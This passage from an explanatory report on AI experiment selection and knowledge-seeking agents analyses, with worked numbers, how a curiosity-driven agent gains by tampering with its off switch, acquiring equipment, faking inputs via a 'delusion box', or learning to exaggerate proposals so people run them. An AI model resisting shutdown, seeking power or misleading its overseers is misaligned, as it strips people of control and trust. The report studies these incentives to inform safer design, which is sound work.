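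Another approach is to trust the data less. When Sloman and colleagues set the assumed errors in their straight-line model ten times as large, the active learning bias almost disappeared. The improvement was nearly the same when they kept the original choice of experiments, so it came from drawing more cautious conclusions. However, this approach requires more data to establish real effects.

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* builds this caution into the score. It imagines an opponent who may change the model's predictions, within a fixed budget, to make each experiment as uninformative as possible. The resulting robust EIG depends on a trust level α between 0 and 1. When α is close to 1, it is approximately:

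robust EIG = EIG − ½(1 − α) × variance of the information gained

The method gives an experiment a lower score if its benefit depends heavily on which result turns up. After the experiment, it raises each theory's likelihood to the power α, so the data change the theories' probabilities less. In a simulated comparison of two treatments, the best setting reduced the typical error by about a third compared with ordinary EIG, but by only 4 percent in a straight-line problem.

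In that straight-line test, the model's noise was wrong but its shape was correct. If the true relationship is a curve, robust EIG still ranks the two ends first, because it discounts measurements everywhere without favouring the centre. The experimenter also has to choose α before seeing the data, and a low value can make the design too conservative. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) uses a related score that did about as well as ordinary EIG when the model was right and tended to do better when it was wrong.

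Widening the class of models addresses the cause more directly. If the model allows quadratic curves, the most informative places to measure are −1, 0 and 1, and the error in the first example disappears. But if the true curve is y = x³, which equals x at those three points, the model fits y = x perfectly and is wrong by up to 0.38 between them. Very flexible models, such as Gaussian processes, assume only that nearby settings give similar results. They avoid many of these errors but need more data, and their constants rarely mean anything to a scientist.

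### Whether keeping many theories is enough

Scientist AI is meant to consider every plausible theory, weighted by its posterior probability. If it did so exactly, the true theory would be among them, and the system would favor experiments in unmeasured regions because some theories would predict surprises there. In practice, whether it selects those experiments depends heavily on how much probability it gives those theories.

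Suppose, in a simplified version of Cang's task, that theories with a peak have a total probability of 10 percent, divided equally among 14 possible places. A measurement in one of those places would show whether the peak was there, and its EIG would be 0.06 bits. A measurement where two equally likely smooth curves differ by 0.68 times the noise would have an EIG of 0.08 bits, so the search would start there. Once one of those curves was 90 percent probable, measuring there again would have an EIG of only 0.03 bits, so the search would move into the gap and, unlike GPT-6.1-Sol, escape the wrong model.

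Scientist AI's prior favours short theories, which would slow its escape from a wrong model. If describing a peak took seven extra bits, the theories with a peak would together start with less than 1 percent of the probability. A measurement in the gap would then provide less than 0.01 bits of information, and the search would stay on the smooth curves far longer. If the generator never proposed a peak, that measurement would provide no information about one. Cang's trials suggest this is a realistic danger, since both models could write equations with peaks but rarely did so until one appeared in their data.

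Sampling experiments in proportion to EIG, as Bengio and colleagues propose, gives some protection. With the straight line, about a third of the measurements would eventually fall in the middle half of the interval. The line would settle at a height of about 0.45, and measurements at the centre would miss it by more than four times the noise. A model with only straight lines would still contain no better theory, so something outside the posterior would have to detect the misfit and request new theories from the generator.

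Keeping many theories therefore mostly moves the problem to the choice of theories and their prior probabilities. This still helps because people can inspect the list and add to it, and a larger list leaves fewer experiments for which every theory happens to predict the same result. But it does not replace experiments chosen without any theory. A scaffold can reserve part of the budget for these and use a few lines of code to place them in the widest gaps between existing data points. This rule works the same way however wrong the theories are.

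## Agents rewarded only for learning

A system that plans long sequences of experiments is already somewhat like an agent. Theorists have studied knowledge-seeking agents, which are rewarded only for learning. These agents have no other task, so if one protects itself or gathers power, the reward for learning must be the cause.

### From surprise to information

*Towards Information-Seeking Agents* (Bachman, 2016) traces discussion of such behaviour in machines back at least to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991. In one of his designs from that year, a model predicted what would happen next, and a controller earned reward when the prediction was wrong. The controller therefore learned to go where the model still predicted poorly.

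Laurent Orseau gave the idea a much more general form in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). He started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical ideal of a reinforcement learner. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives shorter programs more probability, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but theorists can use it to prove things about agents that reason perfectly. Orseau kept AIXI's way of reasoning but removed the external rewards.

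In this first version, every theory is deterministic, so an observation rules out all the theories that predicted something else. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau give the agent a higher score when the theories that still fit its observations have less total prior probability. Suppose there are eight equally likely theories. An experiment that divides them four and four always leaves 50 percent of the probability, while one that divides them seven and one leaves 78 percent on average, so the agent prefers the even split. The agent is scored at a future time, so it will accept a useless step now if that makes a better experiment possible later.

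Orseau proved that, for certain planning horizons, this agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that the value of its choices approaches the best achievable from the situation it has reached.

The design fails when the world contains chance. As Orseau told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, the 2011 agent may treat noise as information and stare at a detuned television forever. Suppose the screen shows one of 1,024 patterns at random, and there is also a button that either turns on a light or does nothing, with equal probability. If the agent already knows that the screen is random, the two kinds of reward are:

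| Action | Surprise, first time | Surprise, later | Information gain, first time | Information gain, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the screen | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Press the button | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

An agent rewarded for surprise never leaves the screen, but one rewarded for information gain presses the button, because all its theories make the same predictions about the screen and no pattern can favour one over another. If some of its theories predicted a hidden order in the patterns, the agent would watch for a while, but the reward would run out as those theories failed. Another of Schmidhuber's 1991 designs had a similar remedy. It rewarded improvement in the model's predictions, and predictions of pure noise do not improve.

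Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) built the remedy into the general theory in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*. Their agent picks the plan with the highest expected information gain (EIG). This is the same score used to rank single experiments, but calculated from all of a plan's results together. The theories may cover every computable environment, including random ones.

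The main result is that a knowledge-seeking agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. An ordinary Bayesian agent learns to predict the results of its own actions but can stay wrong about everything else, as in a self-confirming equilibrium. A knowledge-seeking agent avoids this because, if its theories still disagreed about an untried action, that action would offer information and the agent would have a reason to take it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, explains that this agent has no trade-off between exploring and collecting reward because they are the same thing for it.

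The result assumes that the true environment is among the theories, so it guarantees nothing if the true environment is left out. *AIXIjs* (2017) says one attraction of these agents is that knowledge is an objective quantity, but only "up to a choice of model class and prior", which people still make.

### Tampering with the inputs

A reward can go wrong if the agent is able to fake it. Ring and Orseau studied this with an imaginary "delusion box", which sits between the world and the agent's senses and lets the agent rewrite anything it is about to observe. They compared four agents:

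| Agent | What earns reward | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | A reward signal among its observations | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeker | Observations showing that a goal has been reached | Fakes those observations |
| Prediction-seeker | Correct predictions of its next observation | Feeds itself something predictable |
| Knowledge-seeker | Ruling out theories | Avoids constant use of it |

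The first three agents can start using the box before they are certain it exists. If a reinforcement learner would otherwise average half the maximum reward, it starts using the box by the time it is two thirds sure that the box exists. The prediction-seeker chooses actions to make its future predictions come true. Scientist AI's training only fits predictions to fixed data, so the two differ even though the prediction-seeker may look like a scientific predictor.

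The knowledge-seeker avoids the box because it already knows whatever it would write there. Orseau told Muehlhauser that, in general, an agent can fake a reward but not new knowledge. He thought, without being certain, that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal that can't be faked. Bill Hibbard's reply, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, proposes another kind of goal, one that refers to the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. Faking the observations doesn't achieve such a goal. This approach needs an accurate model, but Hibbard points out that an agent without one has worse problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

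The protection also depends on how a programmer counts the bits. If the program rewards each bit learned but doesn't penalize each bit lost, an agent that can erase part of its memory could earn reward forever by forgetting a fact and learning it again. Scoring the difference between initial and final uncertainty prevents this.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so that the agent can in effect die. In a simplified case, the ideal reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive, since it can give itself maximum reward for as long as its code stays intact. The knowledge-seeker also tries to survive, but survival is not its only task, because staying intact is not enough to learn anything. Ring and Orseau present these results more as informal arguments than as theorems. They conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the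 best basis for a generally intelligent machine because it behaves as designed. This conclusion is about reliability, and an agent that does exactly what its designers specified can still resist being switched off.

### Why curiosity favours staying switched on

Suppose each experiment yields 0.1 bits, and after each one there is a 10 percent chance that somebody shuts the agent down permanently. The agent can expect to run ten experiments and learn 1 bit. If the chance were 1 percent, it could expect to run 100 experiments and learn 10 bits.

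Now suppose that the agent can spend one step tampering with the off switch. This teaches it nothing, but it cuts the risk of shutdown at each later step from 10 percent to 1 percent. The agent has a 90 percent chance of surviving the tampering step, so its expected total is 0.9 × 10 = 9 bits instead of 1. Tampering would still raise the expected total if it took 21 steps. Orseau and colleagues showed that their agent avoids actions leading to inescapable traps, and for a knowledge-seeker these include permanent shutdown as well as physical hazards such as pits.

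A chooser that scores only the next experiment has no such incentive, because tampering scores 0 bits and the experiment scores 0.1. The incentive appears as the planning horizon gets longer:

| Steps considered | Expected bits if it only experiments | Expected bits if it tampers first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 9 |

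With these numbers, planning becomes harmful when the agent looks seven steps ahead instead of six. The threshold would differ for other risks and switches, and an agent's designers may not know it. A short horizon also doesn't protect against a single harmful experiment that is informative. If disabling the switch were itself the most informative item on the list, an agent planning only one step ahead would select it.

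The same reasoning applies to equipment. An agent with ten microscopes may learn faster than an agent with one, so it can be worth spending some steps that teach it nothing to acquire nine more. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that power-seeking can also be built into exploration directly. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions influence what it later observes, and an agent rewarded for it prefers places where it has many possible actions and only partial knowledge. Such an agent seeks control even when it doesn't need it for another goal.

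This is a special case of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues formally that information is one of those means. Free information never removes an option, because an agent can always ignore it. A knowledge-seeker has information as its final goal, and survival and equipment are means of getting it.

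*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that arguments of this kind often assume an agent will pursue power just because power would help it achieve its goal. People often pass up large gains because of their scruples. This is a fair objection to predictions about systems trained on human writing, which may pick up scruples as well as goals. It does not apply to the ideal knowledge-seeker, which by definition takes whichever plan has the highest expected gain.

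A better reply for this particular agent is that its reward can run out. Its total expected gain cannot exceed its initial uncertainty, which is 10 bits if there are 1,024 equally likely theories. Once it has identified the true theory, it gains nothing by running longer. In the example, 10 bits would last for 100 experiments. At the start, tampering before experimenting would raise the expected total from 1 bit to 5.7 bits. Once three or fewer experiments' worth of information remained, tampering would no longer raise the expected total.

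So the drive fades in a finite class of theories, but in this example it lasts until the agent has learned 97 percent of what it could learn. The total information gain can also be finite for an infinite class, if the prior puts enough probability on a few theories. Otherwise, as Leike's thesis explains, the total may be infinite unless the agent discounts later gains. How long the drive lasts therefore depends heavily on the size of the question. An agent learning which of three mechanisms explains a drug's effect can gain at most 1.6 bits, while an agent rewarded for learning about the whole world would not run out of things to learn on any timescale people care about.

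### Exploration in a dangerous world

Curiosity is also dangerous for the agent itself. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that an agent which explores enough to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or incapacitated. An agent is "incapacitated" if, after some point, it never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause its own destruction with more than negligible probability. The word fits because a person who could not hurt themselves even if they tried would have lost much of their ordinary freedom.

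The proof first shows that such an agent must try everything, over and over. Suppose it has pulled a lever five times and got nothing. Some computable environment is consistent with everything observed so far, yet in it the sixth pull brings maximum reward forever. Because the agent's guarantee covers every computable environment, it must eventually pull the lever again. If the sixth pull fails, the same argument applies to the seventh.

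If each pull of the lever has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, the agent has at most a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 pulls and a 0.004 percent chance of surviving 1,000. Its chance of surviving forever is zero unless the lever goes out of reach.

The theorem's one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. An agent that found such a course of action could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that the theorem's conclusion also holds for the three best-known asymptotically optimal agents, even without this assumption. Two of the three, BayesExp and Inq, explore by temporarily acting as knowledge-seekers. A knowledge-seeker avoids traps it expects, but this does little to protect it from a trap it has not yet learned to recognise.

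The theorem applies to any event that would show up in the agent's history of actions and observations, such as an explosion in the laboratory, and not only to destruction. The agent eventually causes the event or loses the ability to cause it.

The result concerns infinite time and gives no date by which anything must happen. The guarantee that dooms the agent is also extremely demanding, and an agent can be useful without it. AIXI lacks it. Cohen and colleagues describe a simplified relative of AIXI that can take a steady reward of ½ or try an alternative, which gives nothing now but might start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time. The alternative is worth trying at the start. But if a try at step 100 fails, the probability that the alternative will never give a reward reaches 99 percent, and the agent does better never to try again. It may miss the higher reward, but Cohen and colleagues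 consider this reasonable, given what thorough exploration leads to.

Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can get back to any situation from any other, so that no mistake is permanent. That is false of the world as a whole, but people can make it nearly true of a small part of it. Cohen and colleagues point out that parents do this for children by letting them risk a broken arm but not a broken neck. A rack of small yeast cultures in a sealed incubator is similar, since the worst result of most experiments is a dead culture.

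### Letting a person explore

Another way out is to have somebody else take the exploratory steps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee, which acts on its own when it is collecting reward and hands control to a mentor when it needs to explore. The probability of handing over is a weighted average, over exploration periods of every length m, of the term:

min(1, η × EIG of m steps under the mentor / m)

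The constant η sets how readily the agent asks for help. If η is 0.1, a single step expected to yield 2 bits contributes 0.2, and one expected to yield 10 bits or more contributes the maximum of 1. The expected gain includes what the agent would learn about both the mentor's habits and the environment. The full rule also averages over recent estimates, so that the agent sometimes completes an exploration period it has started.

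Cohen and colleagues proved that the probability of handing over to the mentor falls to zero, for the same reason that the survival drive fades. If the agent kept expecting to gain substantial information from the mentor forever, its total information gain would be infinite, which is impossible when the initial uncertainty is finite. They also proved that Mentee eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would.

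They tested Mentee in a simulated 10 × 10 grid, where each square had a 20 percent chance of containing a trap that gave a penalty of 30 at every later step. The mentor knew where all the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed about 7 percent of its steps to the mentor and did better than both the mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The test was small, and a human mentor in a new area of chemistry would not know where all the traps are. The proof also doesn't rule out Mentee entering a trap on its own steps while collecting reward.

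*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) uses human exploration to address power-seeking as well. Its agent is also more likely to call on a human mentor the more it expects to learn, and it does so less and less often over time. In an earlier version of the design, from *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), the agent works with a person in a closed room and can earn no more reward once the door opens. The person's exploration gives the agent the experience to learn this without running its own experiments. Once it has learned this, it has no reason to acquire power outside the room, because that power would come too late to affect its reward.

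The proof shows that the agent is unambitious in the limit. For the period before that, the 2019 paper offers only informal arguments, chiefly that the mentor could teach the agent about the door early on. A proof would be most useful in that early period, when the agent's beliefs are least accurate. "Unambitious" also refers only to power outside the room. If a person inside the room provides the reward, the agent can still have a reason to mislead that person, even if it has little to gain from the outside world.

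## Whether choosing experiments makes a predictor an agent

A knowledge-seeking agent earns reward for learning, which gives it reasons to protect itself and gather equipment. The designers of Scientist AI also plan to train its experiment generator on a score for learning. They call the system non-agentic, but some critics think choosing experiments makes it an agent.

Part of this dispute is about what "agent" means. A thermostat is an agent by some definitions, because it acts to keep a room at a set temperature, but people don't worry that it will resist being replaced. The practical question is whether the system would score better if it changed something in the world besides the result of the experiment. For example, it might score better by staying switched on, getting a larger budget or impressing the person who reads its suggestions.

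### The case that it remains a predictor

In the original design, people run the experiments, and the predictor only supplies the probabilities used to calculate each experiment's expected information gain (EIG). It keeps no memory between queries, so no plan carries over from one experiment to the next. The designers would also rule out tampering with the sources of information and treat the AI's own computations as outside the hypothetical world that a question describes.

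One way to tell a predictor from an agent is to change how people respond to it. An agent selects its outputs for their effects, so it needs a different output when people respond differently. Suppose a chemist distrusts top suggestions and always runs the experiment listed second. In the example of the antibacterial drug, experiment A had an EIG of 0.53 bits and experiment B had 0.36. An agent seeking information would list B first so that the chemist would run A. A predictor would still report the same EIG for each experiment, because each value is the information expected from that experiment if somebody ran it.

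Fornasiere and colleagues write that if two theories fit the data equally well, Scientist AI averages over both and has "no drive to resolve uncertainty through intervention in the world", and that users have no way to give it one. This is true of the estimator, which only returns probabilities, but it is harder to reconcile with an experiment generator, whose purpose is to find interventions that resolve uncertainty. The claim can hold for the complete system only if the generator counts as a separate part and a person asks for each experiment.

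### The case that it becomes an agent

An experiment is an action, and expected information gain (EIG) ranks experiments by one of their effects, how much people can expect to learn. Choosing by EIG involves a preference under the designers' own definition of goal-directedness, because it favours learning over not learning, even though it doesn't favour any theory. Training a network to propose high-scoring experiments also resembles reinforcement learning, from which GFlowNets take much of their method.

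The same program can be described as a predictor or an agent, depending on how its output is used. A chess program that only estimates the chance of winning after each legal move is a classifier. If somebody plays the move it rates highest, the program is a chess player, although nothing inside it has changed. Similarly, the top entry in a ranked list of experiments becomes an action once a robot carries it out.

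Relabelling shows that calling a system a predictor tells us little about its safety. But in the chess example, the preference for winning is in the one line of code that picks the highest-rated move, and anyone can read and change that line. If it picked the lowest-rated move instead, the program would play to lose, using the same estimates.

This defence works only if training made the estimates accurate and did nothing else. If the programmer had trained a network by keeping whatever won games, the preference would be in the network's weights, where nobody can easily read it. How people train a system therefore matters more than what they call its outputs. The risk of hidden goals should rise as training depends more on outcomes in the world and as those outcomes lie further in the future.

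### The older argument about tools

Researchers had a similar argument long before Scientist AI. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023) traces it to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised an AI safety institute for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which calculates which route scores best and displays it, whereas an agent would also drive the route. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work like a tool by default. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied that a tool AI would not be trivial to build and was not obviously what developers should or would build.

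By Karnofsky's definition, a system that ranks experiments is a tool, and it would become an agent only if it ran them automatically. But whether it stays a tool also depends on what people ask it for. *Tools want to become agents* points out that an AI may be one of the most effective resources its owner has, so the best plan for reaching a goal could be to use the AI as an agent. A request for the best way to cure a disease might therefore return a plan to give the AI control of a laboratory, whereas a request to rank 96 solvents could return only an ordering of those solvents.

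In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools because they can choose what to learn from. Adaptive experiments often need less data than fixed ones. For example, a trial that checks its results as they arrive can stop early, and concentrating measurements where they are most needed can be at least 50 percent more efficient than spreading them evenly. Gwern also argues that the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, since an agent can always choose not to act, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. He adds that users want results more than advice, such as reaching their destination rather than getting directions.

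The evidence on active selection supports part of this argument, although the savings are uneven. But the advantage comes from collecting the right data, and a predictor's scores help people do that too. A chemist who always runs the top-ranked experiment will collect the same data as a robot using the same scores. Many of the "actions" that Gwern counts, such as focusing on one part of an input or picking useful training examples, also take place entirely inside a computer and can improve predictions without affecting anything outside it.

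Gwern's argument is weak evidence that a goal-free predictor must know less than an agent, but it gives good reason to expect that users will want agents. A chemist who only copies the top-ranked experiment into a robot's controls adds delay and expense, so a competitor may let the predictor control the robot directly.

### What consequence-invariant training rules out

Training might accidentally give a predictor a goal that nobody intended. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the new safety argument from Bengio and colleagues addresses this danger. Its main requirement is consequence-invariant training, in which nothing may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what its answers would cause. This also applies to choosing between saved versions of the network, so developers may not keep whichever version proved most accurate after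 its release.

The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences. Training can penalise it for giving the wrong probability of an explosion, but not for giving an answer that would lead to one.

Bengio and colleagues express this neutrality as a symmetry. If two possible futures follow the same past and the prior treats them alike, swapping them should not affect how training changes the predictor.

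One illustration uses a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step. People act on the published forecast, so any forecast between 25 and 75 percent for "up" is self-fulfilling. To steer the number towards 5, a predictor could forecast 75 percent for "up" whenever the number was below 5, including at −3 and 3. But the setup is symmetrical around zero, so a neutral predictor must give "up" at 3 the same probability as "down" at −3. If it forecasts 75 percent for "up" at −3, it must forecast 25 percent for "up" at 3, which pushes the number away from 5.

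Under the rule, a predictor could still steer the number towards 0, because pushing inwards from both sides is symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that outsiders would find it hard to check the property by testing a finished system.

The exact posterior is always neutral in this sense, but a real network only approximates it. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

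probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues define R by grouping untrained, randomly initialised predictors by their distance from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of training a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, and nobody can calculate the real ones directly. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider require many false answers that support each other. The bound therefore does not cover an isolated error, such as a guardrail underestimating the danger of a single experiment.

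### Moving agency into the scaffold

Bengio and colleagues anticipate the objection that a competitive AI would have to run experiments. They reply that the component that must stay honest does not have to be the one that acts. People can act, or the scaffold can if it makes every choice by explicit criteria that people have audited. Their examples of acceptable criteria include calibration and predicted harm. They do not mention information gain, but an explicit formula for its expected value would seem to qualify.

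A trained experiment generator is a more awkward case. It cannot be part of the predictor, because consequence-invariance forbids training the predictor on actual or predicted consequences, and the generator's score is a prediction of what would follow from running an experiment. It also does not fit the rule for tools, which allows a tool only if it reduces the predictor's approximation error on the current question. A calculation can do that, but an experiment adds new data and so changes the posterior the predictor is supposed to approximate.

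Bengio and colleagues point out that a system can be agentic even if its predictor is not, and they exclude the safety of agentic scaffolds from their argument. In an interview recorded in April, Bengio said he believed the honest predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees (Wiblin, 2026). The paper published in July leaves the safety case for such agents to future work.

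Some scaffolds will also be much easier to audit than others. Scoring a fixed list of experiments by expected information gain (EIG) takes a few lines of code. In a trained generator, the criterion is spread over all the network's weights, and only the training score is written down explicitly.

A predictor can also have a choice when several answers are correct. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her company is to succeed. Investors will read the answer, so a forecast of either 10 percent or 90 percent may come true. A system that can pick between them has some power over the company's future. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold pick by an audited rule. Heitzig would remove the choice by having the system report a set of probabilities. The system starts with the probability of success if it gives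 no answer. It then adds the probabilities that would result if people acted on any part of the set so far, and repeats this until no new ones appear.

This problem hardly arises in yeast experiments, because a forecast doesn't affect how yeast behaves. It could matter in trials with human volunteers, or when a funder asks whether a research programme will succeed, since the answer could affect its funding. Experiments with equal expected information gain (EIG) leave a similar choice, but the scaffold can choose between them at random.

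### The loop between training runs

Each training run uses a fixed set of data, so a predictor cannot improve its training score by influencing which data people collect. However, Bengio and colleagues allow a future run to include later observations. One version of the predictor could therefore suggest experiments, people could run them, and the results could help train the next version. Over several years, the process would act, observe and learn, much as an agent does.

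Nobody rewards a version of the predictor for the experiments it suggests. Training the next version only makes it better at explaining the data, which now includes the results of those experiments. If the old version had suggested experiments that kept it in use longer, training would not have reinforced that behaviour.

People could undo this separation without changing the training code. Suppose a company makes ten slightly different versions of the predictor, uses each to suggest experiments for a year, and keeps the one that led to the most discoveries. It then makes ten variations of the winner and repeats the process. After five rounds, the company has selected as strongly as if it had picked the best of up to 100,000 versions, based entirely on consequences. This violates consequence-invariance, but a laboratory could have a similar effect just by renewing its contract with the most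 successful supplier.

Data also link one version of the predictor to the next. The safety argument assumes that nobody has selected the data to steer what the predictor will do. Once an earlier version has chosen many of the experiments, whether that assumption holds depends partly on that version. Ordinary errors can also carry over. If one version never proposes measurements in some region, the next will have no data from there. Laboratories could record how they chose each experiment and what they rejected, which would help the next version account for how the data were selected.

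### The design choices that matter

Whether a system that chooses experiments can gain from side effects depends mainly on five design choices:

| Design choice | Less to gain from side effects | More to gain from side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Available experiments | A fixed list that people have checked | Anything the system can describe in words or code |
| Planning horizon | The next experiment | A long sequence of experiments |
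| Training signal | Predicted gain if somebody runs the experiment | Actual gain, measured afterwards |
| Selection | Sampling in proportion to the score | Always taking the highest score |
| Execution | A person who can refuse | A machine that starts automatically |

The list of experiments the system can choose from probably matters most. Breaking into a rival laboratory's server might answer a question better than any honest experiment, and EIG does not penalise it. A system that can only choose among 96 solvents cannot suggest a break-in. If the list is open-ended, somebody has to recognise and exclude every plan of this kind, including those that look like ordinary experiments. Planning further ahead adds another problem because a step that teaches nothing itself can be useful later, as in the shutdown example.

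The training signal determines whether training rewards the generator for influencing people. Suppose an honest proposal would yield 0.5 bits of information if run, but the laboratory runs only 40 percent of such proposals. An exaggerated proposal would yield 0.4 bits if run, and the laboratory runs 90 percent of those. The average actual gain is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 bits for the honest proposal and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 bits for the exaggerated one, so training on actual gain would teach the generator to exaggerate. Training on the gain predicted if the experiment is run would favour the honest proposal, because 0.5 is greater than 0.4.

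Predicted gain is not completely safe, since a generator can learn to exploit errors in the predictions. But those errors are flaws in a computer model rather than weaknesses in the people who use it.

Sampling gives only modest protection. Suppose an open list contains 100 ordinary experiments worth 0.5 bits each and a break-in worth 1 bit. A system that picks the highest-scoring option chooses the break-in every time, while one that samples in proportion to score chooses it about 2 percent of the time. But over 50 independent draws from the same list, the sampling system has a 63 percent chance of choosing the break-in at least once.

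Having a person run the experiment does not change any of the scores. The person can stop a bad choice, but their involvement also means that a system trained on actual gain benefits from being persuasive.

### Three systems compared

Suppose a scaffold ranks 96 solvents by expected information gain (EIG), and a chemist decides which to try. The list of solvents is fixed, each score concerns only the next experiment, and the chemist can ignore the ranking. The chemist and the list together form a goal-directed system, but the chemist was already pursuing the goal without the list. If the scoring system was trained only to predict accurately, it has no incentive to cause side effects. Calling it an agent would add little and cause confusion.

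A policy network trained in a simulator to maximise the information from 30 experiments chooses the early ones for what they make possible later, so it is reasonable to call it an agent, at least within the simulator. Whether it can gain from side effects depends on what the simulator contains. If it can only choose where to measure a signal, it cannot increase its budget or persuade anyone.

Suppose a policy is trained in a simulator to choose experiments and is rewarded for the information they yield. The programmers then make the simulator more realistic by adding a funder, who ends the project after ten experiments unless one result looks striking. The policy can now learn to use some early experiments to get a striking result that teaches little, because this makes another 20 experiments possible. Its reward is still information. A more realistic simulator can therefore make a policy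 better at planning research and also teach it to influence the people who fund that research.

A self-driving laboratory is clearly an agent by the textbook definition King uses. But if its software scores a fixed list of mixtures one step at a time, it benefits no more from side effects than the chemist's list does. The results change its predictions but do not reward the selection rule for good choices. This would be different if a language model wrote its own protocols, planned months ahead and learned from whichever plans had succeeded.

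Automatic execution is still a risk, even without any hidden goal. King warns that AI scientists could connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. If the model is uncertain about the result of mixing two chemicals, a robot that follows a simple rule can mix them even when the combination is dangerous.

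## How much robot laboratories do without people

It is no longer unusual for a robot to mix chemicals unattended, but people still do much of the work around it. They decide what the laboratory is for, build it, refill it, repair it and check its conclusions. This division of work matters to the case for a goal-free predictor because, if the best results had come from machines that chose their own aims, leaving goals out of the design would seem likely to give worse results.

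### Testing hypotheses about yeast

Adam, which Ross King's group began operating at the end of 2005, investigated a gap in what biologists knew about yeast. They knew that yeast makes certain enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, but not which genes code for them. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, describe how Adam looked for the missing genes:

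1. Pick an enzyme that yeast has but whose gene is unknown.
2. Find genes for the same enzyme in other organisms.
3. Search the yeast genome for similar genes. Each match is a hypothesis.
4. Use a model of yeast's chemistry to choose nutrients that should matter to a strain without that gene.
5. Grow that strain and normal yeast with and without the nutrients, and compare their growth.

Adam could set up as many as 1,000 experiments a day, and each usually ran for four days. It tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of them. Researchers then verified three of the conclusions by hand and found support for another six in the literature.

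People chose the type of question, supplied the yeast strains and other materials, wrote the model of yeast's chemistry, and corrected conflicts they noticed between the model and a public database. The system did the rest using sequence comparison, logic and statistics, and a scaffold around a predictor could do it in much the same way.

King's current group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has combined this approach with language models. In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026), a program searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns, and a regression linked those patterns to amino acid levels in cells. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, including one that extra arginine would protect yeast from lithium. The system selected some of the hypotheses with the largest regression weights, and GPT-4o, now an old model,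 designed experiments to test them. Eve, a robot scientist originally built to screen drugs, grew the yeast and measured its growth.

The system assessed nine hypotheses, eight with new experiments and one with stored data:

| Result | Hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Effect in the predicted direction | 3 |
| Effect in the opposite direction | 3 |
| No clear effect | 3 |

The system correctly predicted the direction of half the clear effects, which is what guessing would achieve on average. Nine cases are too few to measure its accuracy, but they give no sign that the hypotheses were better than chance. Each hypothesis also assumed that the added nutrient would build up inside the cells. This happened for only one of the three successful predictions, that arginine makes caffeine more harmful to yeast.

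The experiments were still useful. Lysine protected yeast from a very concentrated sugar solution, although the hypothesis had predicted harm. In another test, glutamate and formic acid interacted unexpectedly, and the system used those data to rank other compounds that might help yeast tolerate the acid. It tested the highest-ranked compound in stock, aminoadipate, which partly protected the yeast. This was the study's only complete cycle from a result to a new hypothesis and experiment.

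People reviewed every experimental plan for safety, prepared stock solutions, occasionally moved plates and carried files between machines that were not on a network. Brunnsåker and colleagues write that the system needed no intellectual input beyond defining its scope and limits. They recommend that future work select hypotheses for information gain, which the regression weights do not measure.

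### Searching for the best candidate

Adam tested explanations, whereas Eve's original task was to find drugs. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes how people engineered yeast strains to depend on a parasite's version of an essential enzyme. Another strain depended on the human version. A promising drug slows the growth of the strains with the parasite's enzyme but not the strain with the human one. Each test took about one person-month to develop and cost about $15,000.

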